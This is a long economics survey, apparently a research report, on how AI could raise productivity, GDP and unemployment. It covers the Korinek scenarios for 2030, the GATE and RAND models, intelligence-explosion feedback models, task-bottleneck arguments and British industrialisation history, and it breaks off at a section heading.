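The gains are in natural logarithms, so a gain of 0.45 multiplies productivity by e^0.45, or 1.57, which is the same as cutting the cost of an instance by 36 percent. A gain of 0.80 more than doubles productivity.

The starting values come mostly from data. Korinek and colleagues estimate the tasks affected from records of which tasks people bring to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, giving half weight to use that only assists a worker. They base the fraction of instances on a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. These firms employed 32 percent of workers but used AI for only a few tasks and some of the time, so the researchers chose 10 percent. This figure is a judgement, and doubling it would double AI's present task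 share.

The starting gain of 0.30 to 0.45 reflects field trials and results at leading firms. An estimate from conversations with Claude was far higher, at 1.6, or a fivefold increase in productivity. People may use Claude mainly where it helps most, and a conversation does not record all the checking and correcting that follows.

To get from 2026 to 2030, the first two inputs follow logistic curves, the S-shaped paths that new technologies have often followed:

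share at time t = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where k is the speed and t₀ is the date when the share reaches half its ceiling. For the fraction of instances done with AI, the ceiling is 100 percent. In the substantial scenario k is 0.51, so the ratio of instances done with AI to those done without it grows by a factor of e^0.51, or 1.67, each year. From 10 percent in mid-2026, use rises to 16 percent after one year, 24 percent after two and 34 percent after three, and reaches 40 percent at the start of 2030. The ceiling for the tasks AI affects is 62 percent, which is cognitive work's share of employment. All physical work stays out of reach.

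Korinek and colleagues choose the 2030 values themselves, and the curve only fills in the years leading up to them. Its shape helps explain why the scenarios look alike for so long. At the start of 2028, AI does about 2, 4 and 7 percent of labour's tasks in the three scenarios, compared with 4, 12 and 30 percent two years later. Early data could rule out the extreme scenario well before they could distinguish between the other two.

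### Why a 3 percent productivity gain adds 8 percent to GDP

For the substantial scenario, the task formula gives

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

a TFP gain of about 3 percent. AI does 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent of the tasks that labour did before AI. Those tasks received 60 percent of all spending in 2024, the base year, and machines and other capital did the rest. AI therefore does work that accounted for 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 percent of base-year spending. Both figures are AI task shares, and mixing them up causes a large error. Multiplying 12 percent by 0.45 without the labour share would give 5.4 percent and overstate the TFP gain by two thirds.

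GDP rises by 8.3 percent in this scenario, much more than TFP, because the economy also acquires more capital. When AI takes over a task, the firm stops paying a worker for it and pays for computers instead. Demand for capital rises, its net return goes up from 6.5 to 7.0 percent a year, and investors respond by supplying 13.8 percent more of it. Growth accounting shows how much this matters. In log points, which can be added up where percentages can't, the contributions are:

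- 3.1 from TFP, including a small amount from faster research
- 5.4 from capital, which is 12.9 points more capital times its average income share of 0.42
- −0.5 from lower employment

The total is 8.0 log points, or 8.3 percent. Nearly two thirds of the AI output gain therefore comes from additional machines. Society has to pay for them by consuming less or borrowing from abroad, so the GDP figure overstates how much better off people are.

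The result depends on how readily investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 3, meaning that the capital stock grows 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental price. They also report results for other values:

| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, substantial | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4% | +21.3% | −1.6% | −9.2% |
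| 3 | +8.3% | +32.4% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| 6 | +9.1% | +37.2% | +3.7% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +43.3% | +5.6% | +30.1% |

All figures are for 2030, relative to a path without AI. If capital is scarce, its owners take more of the gain, and wages can fall even as output grows.

An elasticity of 3 looks optimistic for such a short period. The model economy has capital worth 3.5 years of GDP, so 13.8 percent more capital costs about half a year of GDP. The extreme scenario has 56 percent more, worth almost two years of GDP, so investors would have to spend more than half of GDP every year for three and a half years, on top of normal investment. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their value is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They argue that AI needs mostly computers, which a world market finances and firms can install in a year or two. Falling computing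 costs could also reduce the investment needed. But the price of computer equipment rose sharply in 2026 under a far smaller building boom, so the GDP figure for the extreme scenario is probably too high even if AI improves and spreads as fast as the scenario assumes.

### Results to 2030

| Outcome at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
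| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario amounts to ten extra months of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster in the final year than it did in the best year of the 1990s dot-com boom, when US GDP grew 4.7 percent. The labour share also falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980.

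In the extreme scenario, the economy is 32 percent larger than it would be without AI, but labour's share of income falls from about 60 percent to 45 percent, so total labour income barely changes. Almost all the additional income goes to owners of capital, who receive 81 percent more. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less, while wages in other occupations rise by a third because the labour that AI cannot replace becomes scarce.

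Unemployment rises because cognitive workers who lose their jobs cannot immediately become nurses or electricians, and because wages for the remaining cognitive jobs fall too slowly to keep everyone employed. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of any gap between the actual wage and the market-clearing wage closes within a year. There is no agreed estimate of this speed, and the results for workers depend heavily on it. If wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, cognitive unemployment would be only 2.6 percent, but cognitive wages would be 42 percent below their path without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, unemployment would reach 24 percent while cognitive wages rose slightly. GDP varies much less, from 29 to 37 percent above the path without AI. The model is therefore a better guide to total output than to how losses are divided among workers.

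The 15.4 percent growth rate is temporary, because growth in this model comes mainly from AI taking over tasks, and the number of tasks is limited. About half of the growth comes from total factor productivity and most of the rest from additional capital. Models in which AI speeds up its own improvement can produce lasting acceleration, but Korinek and colleagues leave that feedback out. Even in their extreme scenario, research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, though they regard this as a lower bound.

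### What US adults expect

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 through the polling company Morning Consult. Respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new occupation. Three quarters expected AI to write routine business emails that well by 2030, and 58 percent expected it to build and maintain a working software product by then. Thirty-nine percent expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then, and another 40 percent thought it never would.

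The researchers translated each person's answers into model inputs and calculated the resulting economic outcomes. Among the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, the median results were GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI, growth of 5.3 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent. These are close to the substantial scenario, though the middle half of the GDP results ranged from 3 to 19 percent above the path without AI. The respondents did not forecast GDP themselves, so the figures depend on the model as much as on public opinion.

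The estimates also depend on how survey answers are converted into a share of cognitive work. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which the researchers counted as 71 percent of cognitive work. When cognitive workers were asked about their own jobs, their median answer was that AI would be able to do 27 percent of the work. Using 27 percent would reduce the fraction of labour's tasks that AI affects from 44 to 17 percent. With the other median answers unchanged, the task formula's TFP gain would fall from 4.6 to 1.8 percent. The survey shows that people's expectations vary enormously, but it only weakly supports any particular scenario.

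### Errors in the formula and in its inputs

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes because it holds a task's share of spending fixed even after the task gets cheaper. It overstates the gain if the elasticity of substitution is below one and understates it if the elasticity is above one.

| Case | Simple formula | Exact result, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial scenario | 0.032 | 0.029 |
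| Extreme scenario | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| Law firm's contract review | 0.230 | 0.142 |

These are log gains from AI's use in production alone. In the law firm's case, the cost of a review falls by 90 percent, or 2.3 in logs. The simple formula gives a TFP gain of 26 percent, while the exact formula gives 15 percent. The gain would be 9 percent if clients bought no additional reviews. Korinek and colleagues avoid the simple formula's error by using exact solutions in their simulations and the simple formula only for explanation.

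For most published estimates, however, the error from the formula is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The formula multiplies the inputs together, so their errors multiply too. If three inputs are each 50 percent too high, the result is about 3.4 times what it should be. The economists Aghion and Bunel, whose work Cunningham summarises, used Acemoglu's formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure.

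Multiplying the average saving by the average use can also understate the total saving, because firms tend to use AI where it helps most. Suppose AI saves 50 percent on one task and 10 percent on another of equal size, and firms use it for 80 percent of the first and none of the second. The average saving is 30 percent and the average use is 40 percent, which multiply to 12 percent, but the true saving is 20 percent. Korinek and colleagues avoid this error by averaging the gain only over the task instances that AI performs. No survey measures that average, so they have to take it from trials. Trials may overstate the gain if researchers choose tasks that suit AI, which is why Filippucci and colleagues rely on the three most precise estimates instead of the largest ones.

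Task exposure scores also go out of date quickly. The OECD estimates use ratings of the language models available in 2023. Adding software that could be built on top of those models raises exposure in the most affected sectors from about 50 to as much as 80 percent of tasks, but the ratings do not cover later improvements in the models themselves. The trials are similarly old. Arnon's list includes experiments with ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early coding assistants. An estimate based on these sources is best read as the effect of spreading the AI of 2023 through the economy.

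Korinek and colleagues reduce the problem by starting from actual use, but they still take their 2030 values from the range in the 2024 ratings. Even in their extreme scenario, the fraction of tasks that AI affects is only near the top of that range. "Extreme" therefore describes how quickly firms adopt AI at least as much as how capable AI becomes, and the scenario is not an upper limit on capability.

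Adoption may be the hardest input to check. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that 56.1 percent of businesses in data from the payments company Ramp were paying for AI in August 2026, only 0.4 percentage points more than a month earlier. This figure counts a firm that buys one subscription the same as one that automates its whole accounts department. It can therefore level off, as it seems to be doing, while firms hand over more of their work to AI, and the scenarios depend on how much they hand over. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Nolan that, apart from coding agents, AI companies had not yet built a product that meaningfully raises productivity for most white-collar workers. If that is right, the modest scenario fits 2026 better than the others, though it does not settle what will happen by 2030.

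### What the scenarios leave out

Some of the factors that Korinek and colleagues list as omitted would make growth faster. They assume no rapid progress in robotics, so humans still do all physical work, which is largely why they stop at 2030. They also leave out improvements in tasks that machines already did before 2024, and the value of AI that people use at home, though most of that value would not appear in GDP anyway.

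Other factors that the model omits would slow growth. The model calculates what the economy can produce and assumes that someone buys it. But workers who lose their jobs spend less, so firms sell less and may lay off more people. This feedback matters little in the modest scenario but a lot in one where almost 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. The researchers also leave out business cycles, financial disruption and political responses.

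The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas doubt that growth can reach double digits in the next decade. As Nolan reports, Moll argues that this would require five things: automation spreads faster than it ever has, people keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, demand absorbs the new output, no major cyber incident undermines trust and investment, and AI improves itself through automated research. The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent without self-improvement, so one very fast year does not strictly require it. The scenario does rely on rapid adoption and sufficient demand, and the model contains no cyber incidents.

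The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, so each path shows GDP if no AI disaster occurs. A forecast of average GDP would have to account for possible disasters.

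## Deriving AI's share from models of automation and growth

The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues take the pace of AI progress as given. But if AI made the economy much larger, companies could spend part of the extra output on more chips and research, which would improve AI and raise output again. Some economists model this loop directly by letting investment determine which tasks AI can do, so their models calculate AI's share of tasks instead of assuming it. The result depends on how much computing power it takes to automate a task and how much output depends on the tasks that AI can't do, and nobody has measured either well. With some values the loop fades out, while with others growth exceeds 30 percent a year.

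### How GATE turns investment into output

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which represents this loop in the world economy. In the model, an imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and investment to maximize the total value of consumption over time. The planner can invest in AI chips, research on better chips, research on better software, or ordinary capital such as factories.

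In the model, the cost of buying chips rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, and about 30 percent of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Research offsets these costs by making computing cheaper. If H is the computing that a dollar of hardware provides per year, and S is the efficiency of software relative to 2025, then a dollar buys H × S of "effective compute". Doubling H and quadrupling S therefore gives eight times as much per dollar. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better chip designs improve only new chips. Research spending has diminishing returns. With the default settings, doubling the budget for hardware research speeds up hardware progress by only about 10 percent.

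The planner then splits effective compute between training models and running them. The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. More training automates new tasks only above a threshold, after which each tenfold increase adds the same fraction of tasks until AI can do them all. If full automation needs 100,000 times as much training as the threshold, each tenfold increase adds about 20 percent of tasks. Using more compute to run a model can partly replace training. In the paper, a hundredfold increase in the compute used to run a model typically replaces a tenfold increase in the compute used to train it.

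"Digital workers" run on the computing that is not used for training. The number of digital workers on a task is the computing assigned to it divided by the computing needed to match one person. On tasks that AI can do, people and digital workers are interchangeable. People do all the other tasks, and by default they can move freely to those tasks when AI automates their old ones.

Finally, the model calculates output as

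Y = A × T^(1 − α) × K^α,

where K is ordinary capital, α is 0.35, T combines all the labour tasks, and A is a constant. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, so tasks are complements. The planner divides the resulting output again, and the cycle repeats.

### What GATE predicts

According to Epoch AI's announcement of its *GATE* model (2025), investment in computing may exceed 10 percent of world GDP, around 50 times its level at the time. In the model, the economy grows by 6 to 60 percent a year during the years of automation, which is 2 to 20 times its recent average of 3 percent.

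Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, relate growth to the fraction of tasks automated. With the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI has automated 50 to 70 percent of them. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back much more.

Some of the model's predictions are already wrong. Its planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and more than 100 times Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of $219 billion for US spending on AI computing that year. The model also predicts 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Epoch AI therefore added three optional assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much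 work AI can ever automate, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. The first two assumptions reduce initial investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still far above actual investment.

Potlogea and Ho treat this gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it is at least as good evidence against the model. The default planner knows that full automation is possible and how much computing it takes, and automation is worth most of the roughly $50 trillion that the world pays workers each year. Real investors know neither, and even when the model slows investment to account for uncertainty, it assumes a 50 percent chance of full automation. GATE also lets software replace people in physical work without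 robots.

Some of GATE's errors push its growth estimates down, though. It holds A constant, so AI cannot speed up progress in medicine, energy or anything else outside computing. Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general dynamics. Someone building a risk scenario could reasonably use GATE's relationship between automation and growth, but not its dates.

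### Tools and agents in the RAND study

GATE assumes that companies will let AI replace people wherever it can. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimates how much growth depends on whether they do. It compares "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with "Agent World", where AI agents also work on their own and help create more agents.

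In Tool World, output depends on capital K, technology A and human workers L:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α).

AI raises output only by helping researchers improve A. In Agent World, N agents join the workforce, each with ω times the productivity of a person:

Y = K^α × [A × (L + ω × N)]^(1 − α).

Suppose α is one third and the economy acquires as many agents as it has workers, each as productive as a person. Effective labour doubles, and output rises by 59 percent (a factor of 2^(2/3)) before any growth in ordinary capital. Agents also work as researchers, so A grows faster too.

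The number of agents rises with the stock of computing hardware. From a takeoff year between 2026 and 2030, it can rise faster than the hardware, because falling computing prices let agents replicate more readily. Sytsma does not know the right value for most of these parameters, so the study uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each parameter from a plausible range, calculates both worlds up to 2045, and repeats this many times. An agent's productivity ranges from 1 to 10 times a person's, investment in computing ranges from 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP, and the number of agents per unit of hardware varies a thousandfold.

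On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World. The median difference is lower, at 2.6 points, because a minority of simulations with enormous growth pull up the mean. In about 2 percent of simulations, Tool World grows faster, typically because agents are inefficient and computing is scarce.

Sytsma variously describes Agent World's GDP in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times Tool World's. If Tool World grows 2 percent a year, a steady gap of 3.8 percentage points would produce a ratio of only about 2.1, or (1.058 ÷ 1.02)^20. The larger ratios probably come from averaging across simulations, where compounding gives the fastest-growing ones extra weight. The median gap implies a ratio of about 1.7, which better represents a typical simulation.

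The 3.8-point difference reflects the assumptions behind the two scenarios. Tool World grows more slowly largely by construction, because the human population limits its workforce and research. In Agent World, agents are at least as productive as an average person in every draw and can substitute perfectly for people, so no human task can become a bottleneck. The study also assumes that the transition goes smoothly and that developers have solved agent safety. Sytsma therefore presents the result as an upper bound on the economic benefits.

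The mean is also sensitive to guesses about the parameters, and narrower ranges could change it substantially. The most important parameters are the number of agents per unit of hardware and the rate of investment in computing, and the study's upper limit for investment is speculative. The study also calculates that, for Tool World to be as attractive as the alternative through 2045, its safety or other unmodelled benefits would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on attitudes to risk.

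In these simulations, the growth advantage is marginal when agents make up 10 to 50 percent of researchers, but it exceeds 15 percentage points a year by 2045 when they make up more than 90 percent.

### When AI research speeds itself up

This jump reflects a feedback that economists usually describe with a model published by Charles Jones in 1995. If L researchers work on a technology of level A, its growth rate is

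δ × L^λ ÷ A^β,

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows down.

AIs that do research change this because better software lets the same chips run more of them. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if AI does all the research, L is proportional to A, the efficiency of AI software. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next.

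Suppose λ − β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41, so the next three doublings take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. Efficiency would double infinitely many times within 3.4 years, which economists call a singularity. If λ − β is −0.5, the first three doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months, and the growth rate falls toward zero even though AI does all the research.

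Past data can in principle show which case applies. When a technology grows at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of A, so λ ÷ β equals the growth rate of A divided by that of research effort. If software efficiency doubled twice while research effort doubled once, the ratio would be 2, and automated research would accelerate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which implies a ratio above one.

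Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each feedback loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for AI software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These estimates are judgements informed by models, and they apply only once AI has automated the research.

A ratio estimated from human researchers may not apply to AI. Running a million researchers at once helps little if each experiment has to wait for the last one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines this problem. AI may also be unable to do some of the work. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled research as a set of tasks and found that automating them could sharply accelerate innovation, but tasks that still need people might cap growth.

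*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies their approach to AI research and finds that acceleration needs two kinds of progress at once. AI has to become capable of more research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will limit the pace. It also has to get more work out of each chip, or automating more tasks will leave fewer chips for each one. Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of progress, meaning the number of doublings that one doubling of cumulative research produces, and both returns must exceed one. The return is 3.45 for capability, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining in 49 percent of simulations. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in most simulations, and existing estimates of its progress differ by a factor of ten. The model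 also does not account for any shortage of chips for training and experiments, which could stop acceleration even if both returns exceed one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines the feedbacks that operate now into one number, the percentage by which the rate of new discoveries rises when software efficiency rises by 1 percent, with human labour and computing held fixed. Progress accelerates only if this number is above one. Suppose that 1 percent more efficiency directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.6 percent, because earlier ideas help with later ones. Suppose it also makes AI 0.6 percent more capable, and each percent of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5 percent. The total is then 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9, so progress slows. If AI became more useful in research and the 0.5 rose to 0.8, the total would be 1.08,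 and progress would accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that acceleration requires each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. The actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and it seems to be rising. This is compatible with Tadepalli's 49 percent because Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether the loop sustains itself today, while Tadepalli calculates whether it eventually would if recent trends in capability and efficiency continued.

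Progress in software can spread to the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve each other's productivity, while higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and financial feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. An estimate for software alone can therefore miss that a sector that could not accelerate by itself may accelerate with help from the others.

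No real quantity becomes infinite, so a singularity only marks the date by which the model must have stopped working. Ord shows that a singularity requires the time for each trip around the loop to shrink towards zero. In the example with accelerating doublings, the eleventh doubling takes 11 days. That might be enough time to rewrite some software, but the GATE paper cites about two years to build a chip factory. Ord also describes an intermediate path on which the growth rate doubles at regular intervals, from 10 to 20 to 40 percent. Growth on this path eventually outpaces any exponential but never reaches a singularity, and the standard equation does not include it.

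### Why AI can do most tasks and earn a small share

Even explosive progress in AI does not guarantee AI a large share of spending, because its price falls too. If AI tasks start with a share s of spending and their price changes by a factor k, while other prices stay the same, their new share is

s × k^(1 − σ) ÷ [s × k^(1 − σ) + 1 − s],

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Let AI tasks start at 10 percent of spending and become ten times cheaper, so s and k are both 0.1. With an elasticity of 0.5, k^(1 − σ) is 0.1^0.5, or 0.316. AI's new share is 0.0316 ÷ (0.0316 + 0.9), or about 3 percent. With an elasticity of 2, k^(1 − σ) is 0.1^(−1), or 10, and the share rises to 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 53 percent.

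| Elasticity | Use of AI tasks relative to other tasks | AI's share of spending | Output gain from the same inputs | Gain if AI became free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3% | 15% | 23% |
| 1 | 10 times | 10% | 26% | unlimited |
| 2 | 100 times | 53% | 90% | unlimited |

AI's share of spending can be small even when AI performs most tasks. Suppose AI takes over tasks that used to receive 80 percent of spending and does them at a thousandth of the old price. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, AI's share of spending is only 11 percent, and the other 89 percent goes to the tasks humans still do. The economy produces almost 20 times as much as before, so losing the AI would cut output by about 95 percent, even if everyone could return to their old jobs immediately.

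The formula covers a fixed set of tasks. If AI then expanded from 80 to 90 percent of the old tasks at the same low price, its share would double to 22 percent. The effects of falling prices and new tasks on AI's share can therefore cancel out, so little can be inferred from a steady share about how fast AI is changing the economy.

GATE uses this relationship in reverse, inferring how many tasks AI had already automated in 2025 from the world's spending on computing. The estimate is very sensitive to how much work AI supplies per task. With GATE's elasticity, if AI received 1 percent of spending on labour tasks and supplied as much work per task as people did, it would have automated 1 percent of tasks. If cheap computing let AI supply 100 times as much work per task as people did, the same spending would imply that it had automated 17 percent.

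### The argument that growth will explode

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked on GATE, have argued that AI could cause explosive growth because an economy can manufacture AI workers. Today, each additional machine adds less output than the last because there are only so many people to use the machines. If machines could also do people's work, that limit would disappear.

Suppose a chip that costs $30,000, roughly the price of an Nvidia H100, could do work worth $60,000 a year. If its owners reinvest 30 percent of that income ($18,000) and the chip loses 30 percent of its value each year ($9,000), their stock of chips grows by $9,000 for every $30,000, or 30 percent a year, without any technical progress, which would make it grow faster. Twice as many workers and machines can produce twice as much with the same technology, and if some of the new workers do research, the technology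 improves as well, so output can more than double. Potlogea and Ho note that Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth draws on these increasing returns, but that a fast enough increase in AI labour could produce explosive growth without them.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the models and reach a similar conclusion about production. If capital can substitute closely enough for labour, growth rises dramatically and the labour share falls towards zero. They find the effect of automating research alone less certain, because constraints on research itself might keep growth bounded.

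They also answer the objection that natural resources would stop such growth. In a standard model with a fixed supply of land, long-run growth equals the growth of technology divided by the income share of the inputs that cannot accumulate. Today those inputs are mainly labour, with a share of about 67 percent. If machines replaced labour, only land would remain, with a share of about 5 percent. With technology improving 1 percent a year, annual growth would rise from 1 ÷ 0.67 = 1.5 percent to 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 percent. Land would limit growth more if other inputs were poorer substitutes for it than this model assumes.

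The weakest assumption in the chip example is that the $60,000 figure stays the same as the number of chips multiplies. If the tasks AI can do depend on tasks it can't do, the value of its work will fall sharply as the supply grows. GATE includes this effect, but Erdil initiated that project and Besiroglu coordinated it, so its results are hardly independent support for their argument.

### The argument that the remaining tasks will hold growth back

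Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that hard-to-automate tasks limit what even very cheap AI can add. The limit follows from the formula for AI's share. If AI did a fraction f of tasks for free, and everyone moved to the rest, output could rise to at most

[1 ÷ (1 − f)]^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

times its old level, assuming that ordinary capital kept pace.

| Tasks AI can do | Maximum output, elasticity 0.5 | Maximum output, GATE's elasticity (0.61) | Years of 30% growth to reach the maximum, elasticity 0.5 |
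|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1 |
| 30% | 2.0 times | 2.5 times | 3 |
| 50% | 4 times | 5.8 times | 5 |
| 70% | 11 times | 21 times | 9 |
| 90% | 100 times | about 350 times | 18 |

These ceilings help explain why GATE produces such fast growth so early, since a few years of explosive growth require much less automation than decades of it. Automating 30 percent of tasks lets output grow up to 2.5-fold, equivalent to five years of growth at 20 percent a year, but that growth ends unless automation continues. Growth of 30 percent a year for two decades would multiply output 190-fold, which, with an elasticity of 0.5, would require AI to do about 93 percent of all tasks.

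The reply to Jones and Tonetti is that the set of human tasks can keep shrinking. If the elasticity is 0.5 and AI automates 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling rises about 2 percent a year. It rises 11 percent a year if AI automates 5 percent of them annually, and almost 30 percent if AI automates 12 percent. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

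That pace is not guaranteed. The last tasks may be the hardest to automate, and people may keep doing some tasks for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. The GATE paper mentions regulations that could reserve work for lawyers and judges, and Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sport and religious services, where customers may want a person. If 10 percent of tasks permanently required people, output could still grow 100-fold, but growth would then depend on making people more productive at those tasks. According to Sytsma's summary, the economist William Nordhaus concluded that explosive growth was not imminent but remained a long-term possibility.

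Much of the disagreement is about the elasticity. The GATE paper bases its value on estimates for the whole economy that range from 0.45 to 0.87. If AI could do half of all tasks, output could rise to at most 3.5 times its current level at the low end of that range and about 200 times at the high end. The studies behind these estimates also did not measure how readily the economy switches between tasks done by AI and tasks done by people, so confidence on either side is hard to justify. The bottleneck argument is much stronger against decades of explosive growth than against several years of growth far faster than any rich country has experienced.

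### Observations that would tell them apart

AI's spending share by itself gives little information about substitution. In Korinek and McKelvey's data, the price of an AI answer fell to a sixteenth in 2024, while AI spending rose about 2.3-fold relative to the rest of the economy. In the share formula, those numbers imply an elasticity of 1.3, which would mean that bottlenecks hardly matter. With the 40 percent annual price fall that Zhu found for a later period, the same calculation gives 2.6. Neither figure measures substitution, because AI was also learning new tasks and gaining new users. A useful estimate would require following the same tasks in the same firms as AI got cheaper, and recording whether those firms spent more or less on them.

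Tracking the tasks that AI still cannot do would be more informative. If the set of these tasks, including physical ones, shrank steadily by 10 percent or more a year, that would strongly support the explosive case. Rapid progress on office work with little change in construction, care and repair would favour the bottleneck case, even if AI's benchmark scores kept rising quickly.

Rising wages would fit both views. Bottlenecks raise wages by making the remaining human work more valuable, but Trammell and Korinek point out that wages also rise quickly when machines are good, though imperfect, substitutes for people. The labour share distinguishes the two cases better. When human tasks are the bottleneck, they take a growing share of spending as AI gets cheaper, whereas when machines that replace people drive growth, the labour share falls towards zero. A few years of data could still mislead,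 since the labour share also falls while AI is taking over new tasks, whether or not the remaining tasks later become a bottleneck.

AI companies hold the best evidence on research feedback. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency is improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what fraction of technical advances AI produces. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about a software explosion, more than all the other inputs combined. If efficiency gains kept accelerating while computing and staff stayed constant, the feedback would be sustaining itself. Faster progress alongside a rapidly growing stock of chips would not show this, because the extra chips could be the cause.

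## Using the Industrial Revolution and later technologies as a guide

Much of the disagreement about AI and growth concerns quantities that nobody has measured for AI, such as how far it can replace human work. Economic historians have, however, estimated how fast steam, electricity and computers spread, how much these technologies added to growth and what their owners earned. If AI follows the timing of steam or electricity, in 2035 it will do roughly 2 to 16 percent of the tasks people did before AI. That range could be much too low if AI can replace people in general, because earlier machines still needed people to run them.

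### Industry's share of jobs and output

The simplest historical share is the fraction of an economy that moved from farming to industry. *The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain* (Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen, 2011) estimates it from poll-tax returns, military surveys, early lists of families by occupation, and censuses. The figures cover England before 1700 and Great Britain from then on.

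| Share of the total | 1381 | 1522 | 1700 | 1801 | 1851 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in farming | 60% | 58% | 38% | 31% | 24% |
| Jobs in industry | 17% | 23% | 35% | 37% | 46% |
| Output from farming | 45% | 39% | 26% | 31% | 20% |
| Output from industry | 30% | 39% | 40% | 31% | 38% |

Farming's share of jobs fell more between 1522 and 1700 than in the next century and a half. In *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, Shaw-Taylor (2025) finds the same early shift among men. The share working in manufacturing, construction and utilities rose from 30 percent in 1601 to 43 percent in 1701, then barely changed for two centuries. Most of these early industrial workers used hand tools. Dating industrialisation by jobs alone would place it before the steam engine.

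The two sets of estimates differ on whether industry's share of jobs kept rising after 1700. Broadberry and colleagues include women and have to guess how many people recorded only as "labourers" worked on farms.

Output shares are also misleading, because they depend on prices as well as quantities. Between 1700 and 1851, the real output of British industry grew twelvefold while that of the whole economy grew sevenfold, yet industry's share of output went from 40 to 38 percent. Industrial goods became so much cheaper relative to food that industry's share of spending did not rise. At 1700 prices, industry would have made up about 57 percent of output in 1851. AI's share of output could similarly stay flat while its real output grew faster than the economy.

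### What steam did and what it earned

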